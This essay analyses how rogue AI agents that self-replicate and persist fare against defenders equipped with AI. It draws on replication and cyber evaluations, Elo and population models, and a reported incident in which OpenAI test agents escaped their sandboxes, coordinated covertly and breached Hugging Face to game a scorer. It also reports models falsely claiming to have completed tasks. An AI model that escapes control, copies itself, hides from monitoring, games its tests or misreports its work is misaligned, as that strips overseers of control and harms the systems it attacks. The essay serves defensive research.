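# Rogue AI agents against AI-equipped defenders: why the capability gap matters more than the agent's own score

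## What autonomy evaluations measure, and the opponent they leave out

AI developers and government institutes test new models for the skills an AI system would need to keep running without human control. They are concerned about rogue agents, which are AI agents that act outside the control and against the wishes of the people responsible for them. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act on a computer. The model writes a command, the software runs it and returns the output, and the model chooses its next step, with no person in between.

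In May 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests the most capable ("frontier") AI models, concluded that models could now run small rogue deployments inside AI companies, according to the podcaster Robert Wiblin. A tester placed inside Anthropic agreed, but also found the models very bad at parts of the job, such as hiding secrets from the AI systems that monitored them.

An autonomy evaluation tests whether an agent can do, without help, what it would need to do to survive or spread independently, such as getting computing power or copying itself. Copying is possible because a model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run it. If an agent has copies on many machines, shutting down one machine does not stop the others. The team that later became METR began this line of testing in 2023 with *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous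 Tasks*, in which Kinniment, Sato and colleagues examined whether agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new obstacles. They called this cluster of abilities autonomous replication and adaptation.

An autonomy evaluation produces an absolute capability score, which is one model's success rate on fixed tasks, without reference to any opponent. Outside the laboratory, a rogue agent would face defenders, meaning any people, organisations or AI systems that try to prevent, detect, investigate or stop it. Examples include a company's security team and a model that reads a cloud provider's logs.

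### How a test runs

Researchers build a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where the agent can't damage anything outside it. They write a task whose end state a script can check and give the agent tools, usually a command line. The script checks the result when the agent declares itself finished or runs out of budget.

*CyberPersistBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests persistence, the ability to keep access to a machine after breaking in. Each task specifies the agent's initial access, the state of the machine, the objective, and a list of checks that the agent never sees. The agent starts with a limited foothold on a compromised machine. Once it has finished, the test software revokes its original credentials, restarts services, kills processes or reboots the machine, then checks for signs that the foothold has come back. A new random code after each disruption stops the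 agent from passing off an old log as new activity. Scoring has six levels, from writing a valid configuration file to surviving a reboot, and an agent earns credit for a level only if it has passed all the levels below.

Models behave differently from one run to the next, so testers repeat each task. Some report the share of attempts that succeed. Others report pass@k, which counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, and this figure can be much higher. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. An agent that succeeds on only one attempt in fifteen, on average, therefore has about a 50% chance that pass@10 will count the task as solved.

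This is a reasonable way to find the upper limit of a model's ability, since one success proves that the model can do the task. But it ignores the consequences of failed attempts. On a network where a clumsy break-in sets off an alarm, an agent that fails the first time may not get the other nine attempts.

### RepliBench

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that has tested frontier models since 2023, published a full suite of autonomy evaluations in April 2025. AISI's *RepliBench* rests on a version of fault tree analysis, an engineering method that starts from an unwanted outcome and works back to everything that must go right (or wrong) for it to happen. The outcome here is an AI agent that replicates across the internet on its own. Working backwards gave AISI four capabilities:

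| Capability | What the agent must manage | Example task |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Extract its own weights from a controlled environment | Move a model's weights to another server past security measures of varying strength |
| Obtaining resources | Acquire money or computing power for new copies | Open an Amazon Web Services account, with simulated email and SMS checks |
| Replicating onto compute | Deploy itself on new systems | Create copies across a network that can then do the same task |
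| Persistence | Keep its access and avoid coming back under human control | Build a command-and-control system across several machines |

AISI split these further into 20 task families. It lists 65 individual tasks in its text but 86 in a figure caption. All the tasks run in a sandbox, with outside services such as payment processors simulated where possible.

Some of the tasks contain obstacles, such as encrypted weights or identity checks, but these obstacles are static. An opponent matters most when testing persistence, because an agent can only avoid being brought back under control if somebody is trying to regain control of it. Yet in AISI's example of persistence, the agent just builds its command system to a fixed specification.

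AISI ran seven frontier models through the suite. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on pass@10 in 15 of the 20 families, and in 9 of 20 on the hardest variants. Models did well on tasks with well-defined interfaces, such as renting servers or sending cryptocurrency. All of them failed the "know your customer" task, in which the agent must get past a simple financial identity check by producing a selfie and a matching fake identity card. Several tried to draw the card with basic graphics code.

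A low score can understate a model's ability, because models sometimes fail for other reasons. AISI saw some models claim to have finished tasks they had never started, and others notice that the environment was simulated and refuse to continue.

AISI reasoned that a model that cannot do all of these tasks probably cannot replicate on its own, but that success on every task would not show that the model could string them together. RepliBench is therefore most useful while models are failing it, and they soon began to succeed at much of it. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on a subset of 11 of the 20 evaluations. By summer 2025, two models were succeeding more than 60% of the time. They remained weakest at the later stages, deploying copies and keeping access to the machines. AISI also noted that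 a real agent would have to complete the steps in sequence while staying undetected, which the separate tasks do not test.

### The scores in 2026

The stringing together came next. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, gave agents a single prompt and a target server running a vulnerable web application. The agent had to find the weakness, steal login credentials, take over the machine, copy a model's weights across and start the model running. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered requests. The group, Palisade Research, ran more than 1,000 experiments in all. These are some of its results on the first target:

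| Model | Success, leaving out refusals | Success, counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |

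The headline figures are those in the middle column. Using them to measure capability is defensible, since an agent that had already gone rogue would presumably not refuse, but it more than doubles the number for GPT-5.4.

The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a Chinese model that anyone can download. This showed that they could install a working model on a stolen machine, but not that they could escape themselves. The Qwen models did copy their own weights. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, exploiting a different weakness each time, with no human help.

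Breaking in was often easier than producing a working copy. Opus 4.5 gained full control of the target in all 37 of the runs it did not refuse, but produced a working copy in only six. Breaking in was easy partly because Air and colleagues gave each target one simple vulnerability and named the machine to attack in the prompt. The targets also had no web-application firewall, rate limiting or intrusion detection.

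Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist who had no part in the study, compared such environments to "soft jelly" in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He thought the result might be far less scary in a company network with "even a medium level of monitoring", because sending 100 gigabytes to every newly hacked machine is very easy to notice. Air and colleagues grant that large transfers and unusual use of graphics processors are detectable in principle, but reply that one replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, while the median company takes 10 days to detect an intrusion. The 10-day figure comes from a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant, so they are comparing the AI agents of 2026 with the defenders of two years earlier.

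Palisade also built a public simulator that combines the measured success rates and copying times. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports a result for Opus of 13,000 copies within twelve hours, given an unlimited supply of targets. The simulator inputs described in the article don't include anyone shutting copies down. Palisade calls the figure an upper limit and expects that hardened defences would stop most attempts immediately.

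The newest replication study is Anthropic's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026), which asked whether small models could spread across cheap household devices such as TV boxes. Models with 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a much larger downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the whole cycle in simplified tests, as did stronger models. If small models keep improving at their historical rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to reach that level by the end of 2026.

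According to Freedom Bunker's partisan write-up, *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026), GLM-5.2 spread to all eight test machines in four of five trials, but through network ports that the researchers had left unlocked. The model was too big to run on the devices it attacked, so it ran on a separate server and installed a smaller model on each device.

The same GLM-5.2 did much worse at keeping access to a machine. It completed 31.5% of the 203 core tasks in Chen and colleagues' persistence tests, even with three attempts at each. Success across the five models they tested ranged from 27.6% to 44.8%, depending partly on the software around the model. They then switched on built-in security controls, such as rules that block unsigned code, in a subset of 128 tasks. Success fell to between 5.5% and 13.3%, a large drop, though its size is approximate because the two sets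 of tasks differ. These controls only enforce fixed rules set by an administrator, and nobody investigates repeated attempts.

### The missing defender

AISI described this gap most plainly in its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 but kept from general release. The tests used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network and requires 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps across them all. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

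The caveats in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* matter as much as the score. The test ranges had no active defenders or defensive tooling, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would trigger security alerts. AISI therefore could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, and limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended and vulnerable ones.

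Without defenders, nobody interrupts an attack, so the agent can reach step 20 as easily by a noisy route as by a quiet one. This makes scores too high as a guide to defended networks. The size of the overestimate is unclear, because without a penalty for alerts the agent has no reason to choose the quiet route. The test therefore cannot distinguish a stealthy agent from a reckless one, and an agent that knew someone was watching might behave more carefully than the one in the test.

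AISI also expected ranges without defences to become too easy to separate the strongest models from each other, and that happened quickly. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes AISI's results from the following month, when a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a second range that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. AISI said its future ranges would include active monitoring and real-time incident response.

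The research organisation RAND reached a similar view by studying novices. Its earlier study, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), measured how much AI helped people with hacking exercises and found no statistically significant benefit. Participants had chatbots from August 2025 and up to eight hours, and almost none solved the harder exercises. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) then tested the same exercises on Claude Code, an agent that works directly on the user's computer, using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each exercise in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the people involved did little beyond restarting processes that had hung.

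Sperisen and colleagues think novices will soon be able to exploit many unpatched systems, if they cannot already. But they add that AI may be strengthening defenders over the same period, which tests of attack alone don't measure. They recommend that evaluations include active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. Such tests cost more to build, and an agent that succeeds against one security team may fail against a more skilled one, so a single success rate no longer describes the agent alone.

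The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* (2026) starts from the same observation, that attackers are constantly competing with defenders, and takes as its example the break-in at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, which the company detected with the help of its own AI agents. Carried over to rogue agents, the argument comes to this:

A rogue agent will face defenders who can also use AI models. If those models are from the same generation as the agent's, the risk depends on the gap between the agent's capability and the defenders'. The agent's score alone is therefore a misleading measure of the risk.

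## How the capability gap determines the outcome

The argument rests on three premises:

1. Success for a rogue agent is a contest with defenders who are trying to stop it.
2. The outcome depends on the capability gap, which is the agent's capability minus the defenders', measured on a common scale.
3. Defenders improve with the same models. As long as they use models of the agent's generation (defender parity), the gap stays near zero.

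If all three are true, a rising score in autonomy evaluations need not mean a rising risk.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a broad version of this argument in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, and in one of its endings a superintelligent AI kills everyone in 2030. Buterin objects that the leading AI in the story gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. He reasons that if the strongest AI can cover the world's forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors and air filters in our buildings. He also argues that attackers would find plenty of holes in software if they alone had a superhuman bug-finder, but that developers with the same tool could find the bugs before releasing the code.

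Attackers and defenders should improve together because their work overlaps. *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* points out that hackers and security professionals both have to understand programming, operating systems and networks, and both search for vulnerabilities. Training that makes a model better at one job should therefore help with the other, though perhaps not equally.

The reassuring conclusion depends on the premise that defenders improve with the same models. Without it, the other two premises offer no comfort, because they imply that the danger is growing if agents improve faster than defenders. They still show that the agent's score alone is not enough to judge the risk, but the score could either overstate or understate it.

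The replies to Buterin show how much depends on this premise. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that a friendly AI of similar strength could prepare countermeasures in time. But he feared that friendly AIs six months behind a hostile one would lose, and said he would be more optimistic if several companies were within three months of the frontier. Tom Davidson replied that six months seemed fine because rolling out physical infrastructure takes years. Both assume that the gap matters, but they disagree about how large a gap defenders can withstand.

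Defenders also have to use the good models they have access to. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, a 2025 paper on organisations with weak security, notes that theoretical results favouring defenders matter in practice only if companies invest in defence. If a company invests nothing, an attacker who invests something will have the advantage.

Even parity would only keep the risk constant. If rogue agents beat their defenders half the time in both 2024 and 2026, the risk would be unchanged but still substantial.

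### Rating the agent and the defenders

Chess offers a convenient way to make this precise. The Elo system gives each player a number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts the result. Equal ratings mean an even game, and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The same formula can describe an agent taking a test:

S = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A − T)/400))

S is the agent's test score, A is its rating, and T is the task's difficulty. An agent succeeds half the time when its rating equals the task's difficulty.

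Researchers already use curves of this shape to compare AI models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fitted one to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks to place model capabilities and benchmark difficulties on a single scale. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) traces the approach to item response theory, a branch of statistics that measures ability and difficulty on a common scale. The zero point of such a scale is arbitrary. Adding 100 points to every rating and every difficulty would not change any prediction, because predictions depend only on the differences between ratings and difficulties.

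For the contest, the defenders' rating D replaces the difficulty of the task:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A − D + b)/400))

P is the agent's chance of success against the defenders. The offence offset, b, is the attacker's advantage when the capability gap is zero, and it is negative if defence is favoured. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) applies the standard chess rating formula to contests between an AI guard and an AI trying to escape its oversight. It gives each model separate ratings for attack and defence, which serve the same purpose as the offset.

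The important difference between the two formulas is that T is fixed, while D can rise. A benchmark is like a chess opponent who never improves. A player who keeps getting better will eventually beat that opponent nearly every time, but the player's record against opponents who are also improving may not change.

The following figures are illustrative and don't come from measurements of any real agent or defender. They use a test difficulty of T = 1200.

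| Agent (A) | Defenders (D) | Offset (b) | Test score (S) | Success against defenders (P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1000 | 0 | 24% | 50% |
| 1500 | 1500 | 0 | 85% | 50% |
| 1500 | 1300 | 0 | 85% | 76% |
| 1000 | 700 | 0 | 24% | 85% |
| 1500 | 1500 | 100 | 85% | 64% |

When the agent and the defenders both rise in capability from 1000 to 1500, the agent's test score more than triples to 85%, but its chance of success stays at 50%. If the defenders only reach 1300, the agent's test score is still 85%, but its chance of success rises to 76%. An evaluator therefore can't use the test score to distinguish the two cases.

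A low score can also understate the risk. An agent rated 1000 fails about three-quarters of its tests, but it beats defenders rated 700 in 85% of contests, which makes it more dangerous to them than the agent rated 1500 is to defenders rated 1300. The attacker can also have an advantage when the ratings are equal. In the last row, an offset of 100 points, whatever its cause, gives the attacker a 64% chance of winning.

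The formula can also convert scores into ratings. If all the tasks are treated as equally hard, the rise in AISI's replication scores from under 5% to over 60% corresponds to a gain of at least 580 points, whatever that shared difficulty is. Defenders who started level with the agents would have stayed level if they had also gained 580 points, but would now be losing about 74% of the time if they had gained only 400.

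P is the chance that an agent succeeds once it has started trying. It doesn't include the chance that an agent goes rogue, so the overall risk could be small even when P is large. Air and colleagues note that AISI saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even as scores rose.

It is harder to determine how much a lead in capability improves the chance of winning. Chess ratings are calculated from game results, so they already reflect this. AI researchers usually measure capability with benchmarks, so they would have to find out separately how much a given benchmark lead helps against a defender. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year on their scale, so a six-month lead is worth about 0.28 units. Their formula multiplies the gap by a slope, which varies from one benchmark to another. In an otherwise even contest,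 a six-month lead would give an attacker a 57% chance of winning with a slope of 1, and an 80% chance with a slope of 5.

Part of the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Davidson may be about this slope. Kokotajlo was also imagining a period of much faster AI progress, when six months would amount to many more units.

### Agents that copy themselves

A single contest is a poor description of an agent that spreads. Defenders may find and shut down some copies while others are making new ones, so the outcome depends on which process is faster. If each copy produces new copies at a rate g per day, and the removal rate h is the share of running copies that defenders find and shut down per day, the number of copies N changes according to:

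dN/dt = (g − h)N

Suppose the number of copies doubles every 10 days when nobody interferes. The growth rate g is then ln 2 / 10, or about 0.069 a day. If defenders remove copies at a constant rate h, the average copy survives for 1/h days. The number of copies therefore falls only if h is greater than g, which means the average copy must survive for less than 1/0.069 days, or about 14.

| Average life of a copy | What happens | Copies after 90 days, starting from 1,000 |
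|---|---|---|
| 20 days | Numbers double every 36 days | About 5,700 |
| 14.4 days | Numbers stay level | 1,000 |
| 10 days | Numbers halve every 23 days | About 63 |

These figures are also illustrative, but they show a sharp threshold: halving the average life of a copy from 20 days to 10 turns steady growth into steady decline. How quickly defenders must remove copies depends entirely on g. Palisade's simulator produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours, which implies doubling about every 53 minutes, starting from one copy. To stop that growth, defenders would have to remove the average copy within about 76 minutes.

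Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, break the growth rate into parts so that it can be connected to the capability gap. In their simplest model, each agent repeatedly tries to add more agents. An attempt succeeds with probability q, and a success adds κ agents on average. During the time one attempt takes, a fraction μ of the existing agents is lost to defenders or to other causes, such as running out of computing budget. The population grows if κq is greater than μ, so the break-even success rate is μ/κ.

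Defenders can affect the outcome both by blocking attempts and by removing existing agents. If each success adds one agent and 20% of agents are lost in each round of attempts, the break-even success rate is 20%. When an attempt is an even contest between equally capable sides, it succeeds 50% of the time, so the agents spread. To reduce the success rate to 20%, defenders would need a lead of about 240 rating points, or less if their extra capability also helped them remove agents faster. Equally capable defenders could therefore contain self-copying agents only by removing more than half of them in each round.

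Crawley and Tanaka's main result concerns agents that work together, whose chance of success rises with their number. In one of their examples, 16 agents succeed in 10% of attempts but need 20% to break even, so the group shrinks. Each doubling of the group reduces the failure rate by only about 2%, but a group of more than about 463 agents would succeed often enough to grow, even if no individual agent became more capable.

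The parameters are invented, and Crawley and Tanaka don't claim that any existing population is near such a threshold. But they point out that OpenAI's published data on groups of agents doing cybersecurity-related tasks covers at most 16 agents, while the company has run about 10,000 at once on a mathematics problem. A test on a small group could miss this kind of growth.

They also assume that the fraction of agents lost stays constant as the population grows. Larger populations might be easier to detect, which would slow their growth. But they might also be harder to contain, since a security team that copes well with ten copies could be overwhelmed by ten thousand.

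### The best-hidden copies

So far we have assumed that every copy has the same chance of being caught. In practice some will be better hidden than others, perhaps because they run on machines that nobody monitors, and this difference greatly affects the outcome.

Suppose there are 1,000 copies, all reproducing at the rate used above. Of these, 990 are poorly hidden and survive for 5 days on average. The other 10 are well hidden and survive for 40 days on average. Each new copy ends up in the same kind of hiding place as the copy that made it.

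| Day | Poorly hidden | Well hidden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 32 | 15 | 41 | 56 |
| 60 | Fewer than 1 | 143 | 143 |
| 104 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The average life across the original population is 5.35 days, far below the 14-day threshold. The total falls by 94% in the first month, and the defenders seem to be winning easily. But the well-hidden group doubles every 16 days throughout. By day 104 the population is back to its original size and consists almost entirely of copies that are hard to find, although no individual copy has become better at hiding.

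Defenders therefore have control only when they remove every group, including the best-hidden one, faster than it reproduces. Neither the average detection time nor the median, which is 10 days for companies noticing an intrusion, can show whether they are doing this. The copies that matter are the ones that take longest to detect, and defenders may not have counted them, because the statistics include only discovered intrusions.

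*Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) compares safeguards to medical treatments. Antibiotics can kill susceptible bacteria but leave resistant strains to cause later infections, and chemotherapy can shrink a tumour while drug-tolerant cells survive. Similarly, a safeguard can reduce a population of AI agents while changing which of their descendants survive.

The effect depends on how much of a parent's advantage in hiding its copies inherit. If new copies landed at random, with 99% in poor hiding places regardless of their parent's situation, each would produce only 0.37 successors on average before defenders removed it, and the population would die out. An agent that got lucky once passes on little of its advantage, but one that has found a type of machine that nobody watches, and can tell its copies where to look, passes on a lot.

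Cadotte also describes how rogue agents can accumulate even when every individual family of them is dying out, if a legitimate system keeps producing new ones. In the growth equation, if rogue copies last 10 days on average, one new copy per day from the legitimate system would maintain a population of about 33, and doubling that supply would double the population. Cadotte proves that if the legitimate population keeps expanding, the expected number of unauthorised copies can grow without limit, even though each leaves fewer than one successor on average. A company that runs more agents every month would therefore need to improve its prevention as well as its removal rate.

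### Where the model fails

The rating formula assumes that one number can describe each side's capability. Suppose one agent is fast and noisy, and another is slow and quiet. One defender reacts instantly to bursts of activity but keeps no long-term records, while a second searches months of logs but takes a week to do it. The first defender beats the fast agent and loses to the slow one, and the second does the reverse. The first defender would need a higher rating than the second to fit the results against the fast agent, but a lower one to fit the results against the slow agent, so no set of ratings can fit both.

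This is a known weakness of Elo. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) shows that Elo can't represent games like rock-paper-scissors, where no strategy is best against every opponent, and proposes ratings with several dimensions instead. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) finds that Elo succeeds in one sense and fails in another when results form such cycles. It also notes that researchers have already used Elo to compare cybersecurity methods.

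AI models are uneven too. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number doesn't capture a model's capabilities. They found signs of specialisation in several Claude models, which did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one involving images. Two models of the same generation may therefore have similar overall ratings but differ considerably at the skill a contest requires, so a defender that matches a rogue agent in general capability may still be at a disadvantage.

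The offset b may also change as capability rises. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, give a simple example with zero-days, which are software vulnerabilities that the developers don't yet know about. An attacker and a defender both search a system that contains 10 vulnerabilities, and the attacker can use only those that the defender has missed. One unit of effort finds one vulnerability on average, and the two sides search independently. With equal effort on both sides, the attacker can expect this many usable vulnerabilities:

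| Effort by each side | Usable vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 |

The two sides are equal in every row, yet the outcome changes. At low levels of effort they mostly find different vulnerabilities, so more searching helps the attacker. At high levels the defender has found nearly all of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling, and found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions. They suggest that better tools for finding vulnerabilities act like extra effort on both sides, and so would favour attackers up to some point and defenders after it.

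The simple version leaves out new vulnerabilities, but defenders eventually gain the advantage only if they find vulnerabilities faster than programmers introduce them. Adjusting for overlap favours the defenders, because if the two sides tend to find the same vulnerabilities, fewer are left for the attacker. An agent and a defender running the same AI model might overlap more than two human teams would.

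Engels and colleagues' framework allows for a less hopeful pattern, in which attackers gain more than defenders from the same increase in general capability. They model skill in each role as a function of general capability that is flat at first, then rises in a straight line, then levels off, and the slope of the line can differ between attack and defence. Suppose that every 100 points of general capability add 100 points to an attacker's rating but only 80 to a defender's. If both sides then gain 500 points of general capability, the offset grows from 0 to 100 and the attacker's chance rises from 50% to 64%, even though the two sides remain equal in general capability throughout. The agent's own score would then be informative even under perfect parity, because a higher score would mean a larger offset.

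Once defence has reached its ceiling, a better model no longer helps the defender. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that the offence-defence balance may be particularly decisive near a performance ceiling, because nobody has much capability advantage left to rely on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that developing AI for defence can also speed up offence, with effects on the balance that are sometimes hard to predict.

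Finally, P is the agent's chance of winning a single contest, and one win may be enough. If an agent publishes its weights and thousands of people download them, shutting down the original doesn't undo the damage. A defender with an 800-point lead loses only about 1% of contests, but over 100 independent attempts the agent has a 63% chance of winning at least once. When P is small, each extra 400 points of lead divides it by ten, so ten times as many attempts cancel out 400 points. An agent could make those extra attempts by creating thousands of copies of itself.

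*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) examines what happens when both attackers and defenders get faster. An attacker has to get through several layers of defence, and each layer gives defenders some time to detect the intrusion. If attack and defence speed up by the same factor, each attempt has the same chance of success as before, but the attacker can fit more attempts into the same period.

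For example, suppose a system has ten layers of defense, and defenders need on average as long to detect an intruder as the intruder needs to get through one layer. A single attempt then succeeds about once in 22,000 times, and 1,000 attempts have a 4% chance of producing a breach. If both sides become ten times faster, the attacker can make 10,000 attempts in the same period, and the chance rises to 36%. Adding three more layers lowers it to about 2%. With the original ten layers, a breach becomes almost certain if the attacker doubles its speed and the defenders don't get faster.

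Lohn's result supports the premise that the gap matters most, since relative speed has by far the largest effect. It also shows that the absolute level matters when one success is enough, though defenders can offset a higher level by adding a few more layers. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent. Lohn notes that the copies in today's worms and botnets usually all succeed or all fail against a given target because they use the same technique. If a thousand copies of one AI model tended to try the same things, their thousand attempts would be equivalent to far fewer independent attempts.

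## How AI-assisted detection and response works: the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

The formulas for contests and for spreading agents reduce the defenders to two numbers, a rating and a removal rate. Real defenders do several jobs, and a model that is good enough for one may be no help with another. Defenders try to keep attackers out (prevention), notice those who get in (detection), work out what they did (investigation) and stop them from doing more (containment). If the attacker is an agent that has spread, someone must also clear it from other people's machines (removal).

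| Job | What goes in | What an AI model can do | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Code, settings and access rights | Search for weaknesses before an attacker does | A list of things to fix |
| Detection | Telemetry, meaning continuous records of logins, programs and network traffic | Separate real warnings from routine noise and link related ones | An alert with a priority |
| Investigation | Logs of the attack | Reconstruct events, decode hidden data, list stolen credentials | A timeline and a list of affected systems |
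| Containment | The list of affected systems | Recommend what to cut off, or do it if it has permission | Cancelled credentials, isolated or rebuilt machines |
| Removal | Evidence of copies on outside machines | Locate the copies and prepare the evidence | Requests to the owners, who may or may not act |

Defenders can fail at any of these because their model isn't capable enough, but also because they act too slowly, can't get access to a suitable model or to the evidence, or have no authority over the machines involved. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, a lack of model capability rarely held the defenders back.

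### How the agents got in

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks built by a team led by UC Berkeley researchers. Each task gives an agent a program with a known vulnerability to exploit. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work to measure the models' full ability. The agents ran in sandboxes meant to isolate them from the internet, but they could fetch software packages through an internal server running Artifactory.

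GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month, took part in the attack alongside an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI at first described the research model as "even more capable". In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI attributed most of the attack to the research model, which it said was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

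Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some of these are probably impossible. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat, and discovered that they could leave each other messages on the Artifactory server. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI's offices to analyse those messages and about 1,300 transcripts of agent runs for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, about 1,200 used the server as a message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

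The agents reached the internet by exploiting flaws in Artifactory that its developer didn't know about. They then found access credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and used them to upload malicious datasets to Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for download. When Hugging Face's servers processed the datasets, they leaked internal data and later ran the agents' commands.

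Hugging Face believes the agents were seeking the reference solutions to ExploitGym, according to a passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. On both accounts, the agents were trying to pass a test, not to survive or spread.

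Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions between 9 and 13 July for its technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The agents spent the first two days escaping and preparing. The main events inside Hugging Face took place over a weekend:

| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since entry |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server discloses internal data, including credentials | 0 |
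| Saturday, 16:07 | The agents run their own commands on a server | 11 hours |
| Saturday, 22:43 | A stolen credential gives them administrator rights over several clusters (groups of machines managed together) | 18 hours |
| Sunday, 16:18 | They obtain database credentials and dozens of keys to outside services | 36 hours |
| Monday 13 July, 00:50 | They download private source code | 44 hours |
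| Monday, 14:14 | Last recorded action, after Hugging Face cuts off network access | 58 hours |

Most of these times come from OpenAI, but the 22:43 and 14:14 entries come from *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of Hugging Face's timeline by the IT firm noze. OpenAI puts the agents' first use of the administrator credential slightly later, around midnight.

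### Prevention

Anyone can upload a dataset to Hugging Face, so its servers handle untrusted material all the time. A filter stopped one early attempt, but it didn't cover the method the agents tried next.

Once inside, the intruders advanced mainly by exploiting ordinary security mistakes. The most serious was a credential, shared by several clusters, that Hugging Face had accidentally linked to a group with unlimited rights. Strict permissions worked where they existed. Hatagale notes in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* that the permission system for Hugging Face's cloud accounts blocked every real attempt to change anything there.

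A careful review could have caught that shared credential without a frontier model. Human attackers could have exploited the same mistakes, but AI agents can try far more routes in a weekend. In *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, Willison (2026) singles out Hugging Face's lesson that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders".

OpenAI's failure is a bigger problem for the argument that equal models protect defenders. Buterin reasoned that developers with the same bug-finder as the attackers could fix the holes first. OpenAI had the same models that attacked it, but the agents found the holes in Artifactory before its security staff did. Having an equal model did not help OpenAI until it used one for defence, and it lists searching its critical infrastructure with its own models among the steps it took after the incident.

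Developers can also try to make their agents less likely to attack anything. OpenAI later tested its models on ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software from its commercial products. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task fell by a factor of up to 100 or more. That is a large effect for a measure that takes little effort, but with tens of thousands of agents running, several could still attempt such attacks even at a hundredth of the original rate.

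### Detection

Hugging Face's security software produces far more signals than its staff can read. A language model sorts through them, and the software links signals that seem related. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face credited this process with revealing the intrusion.

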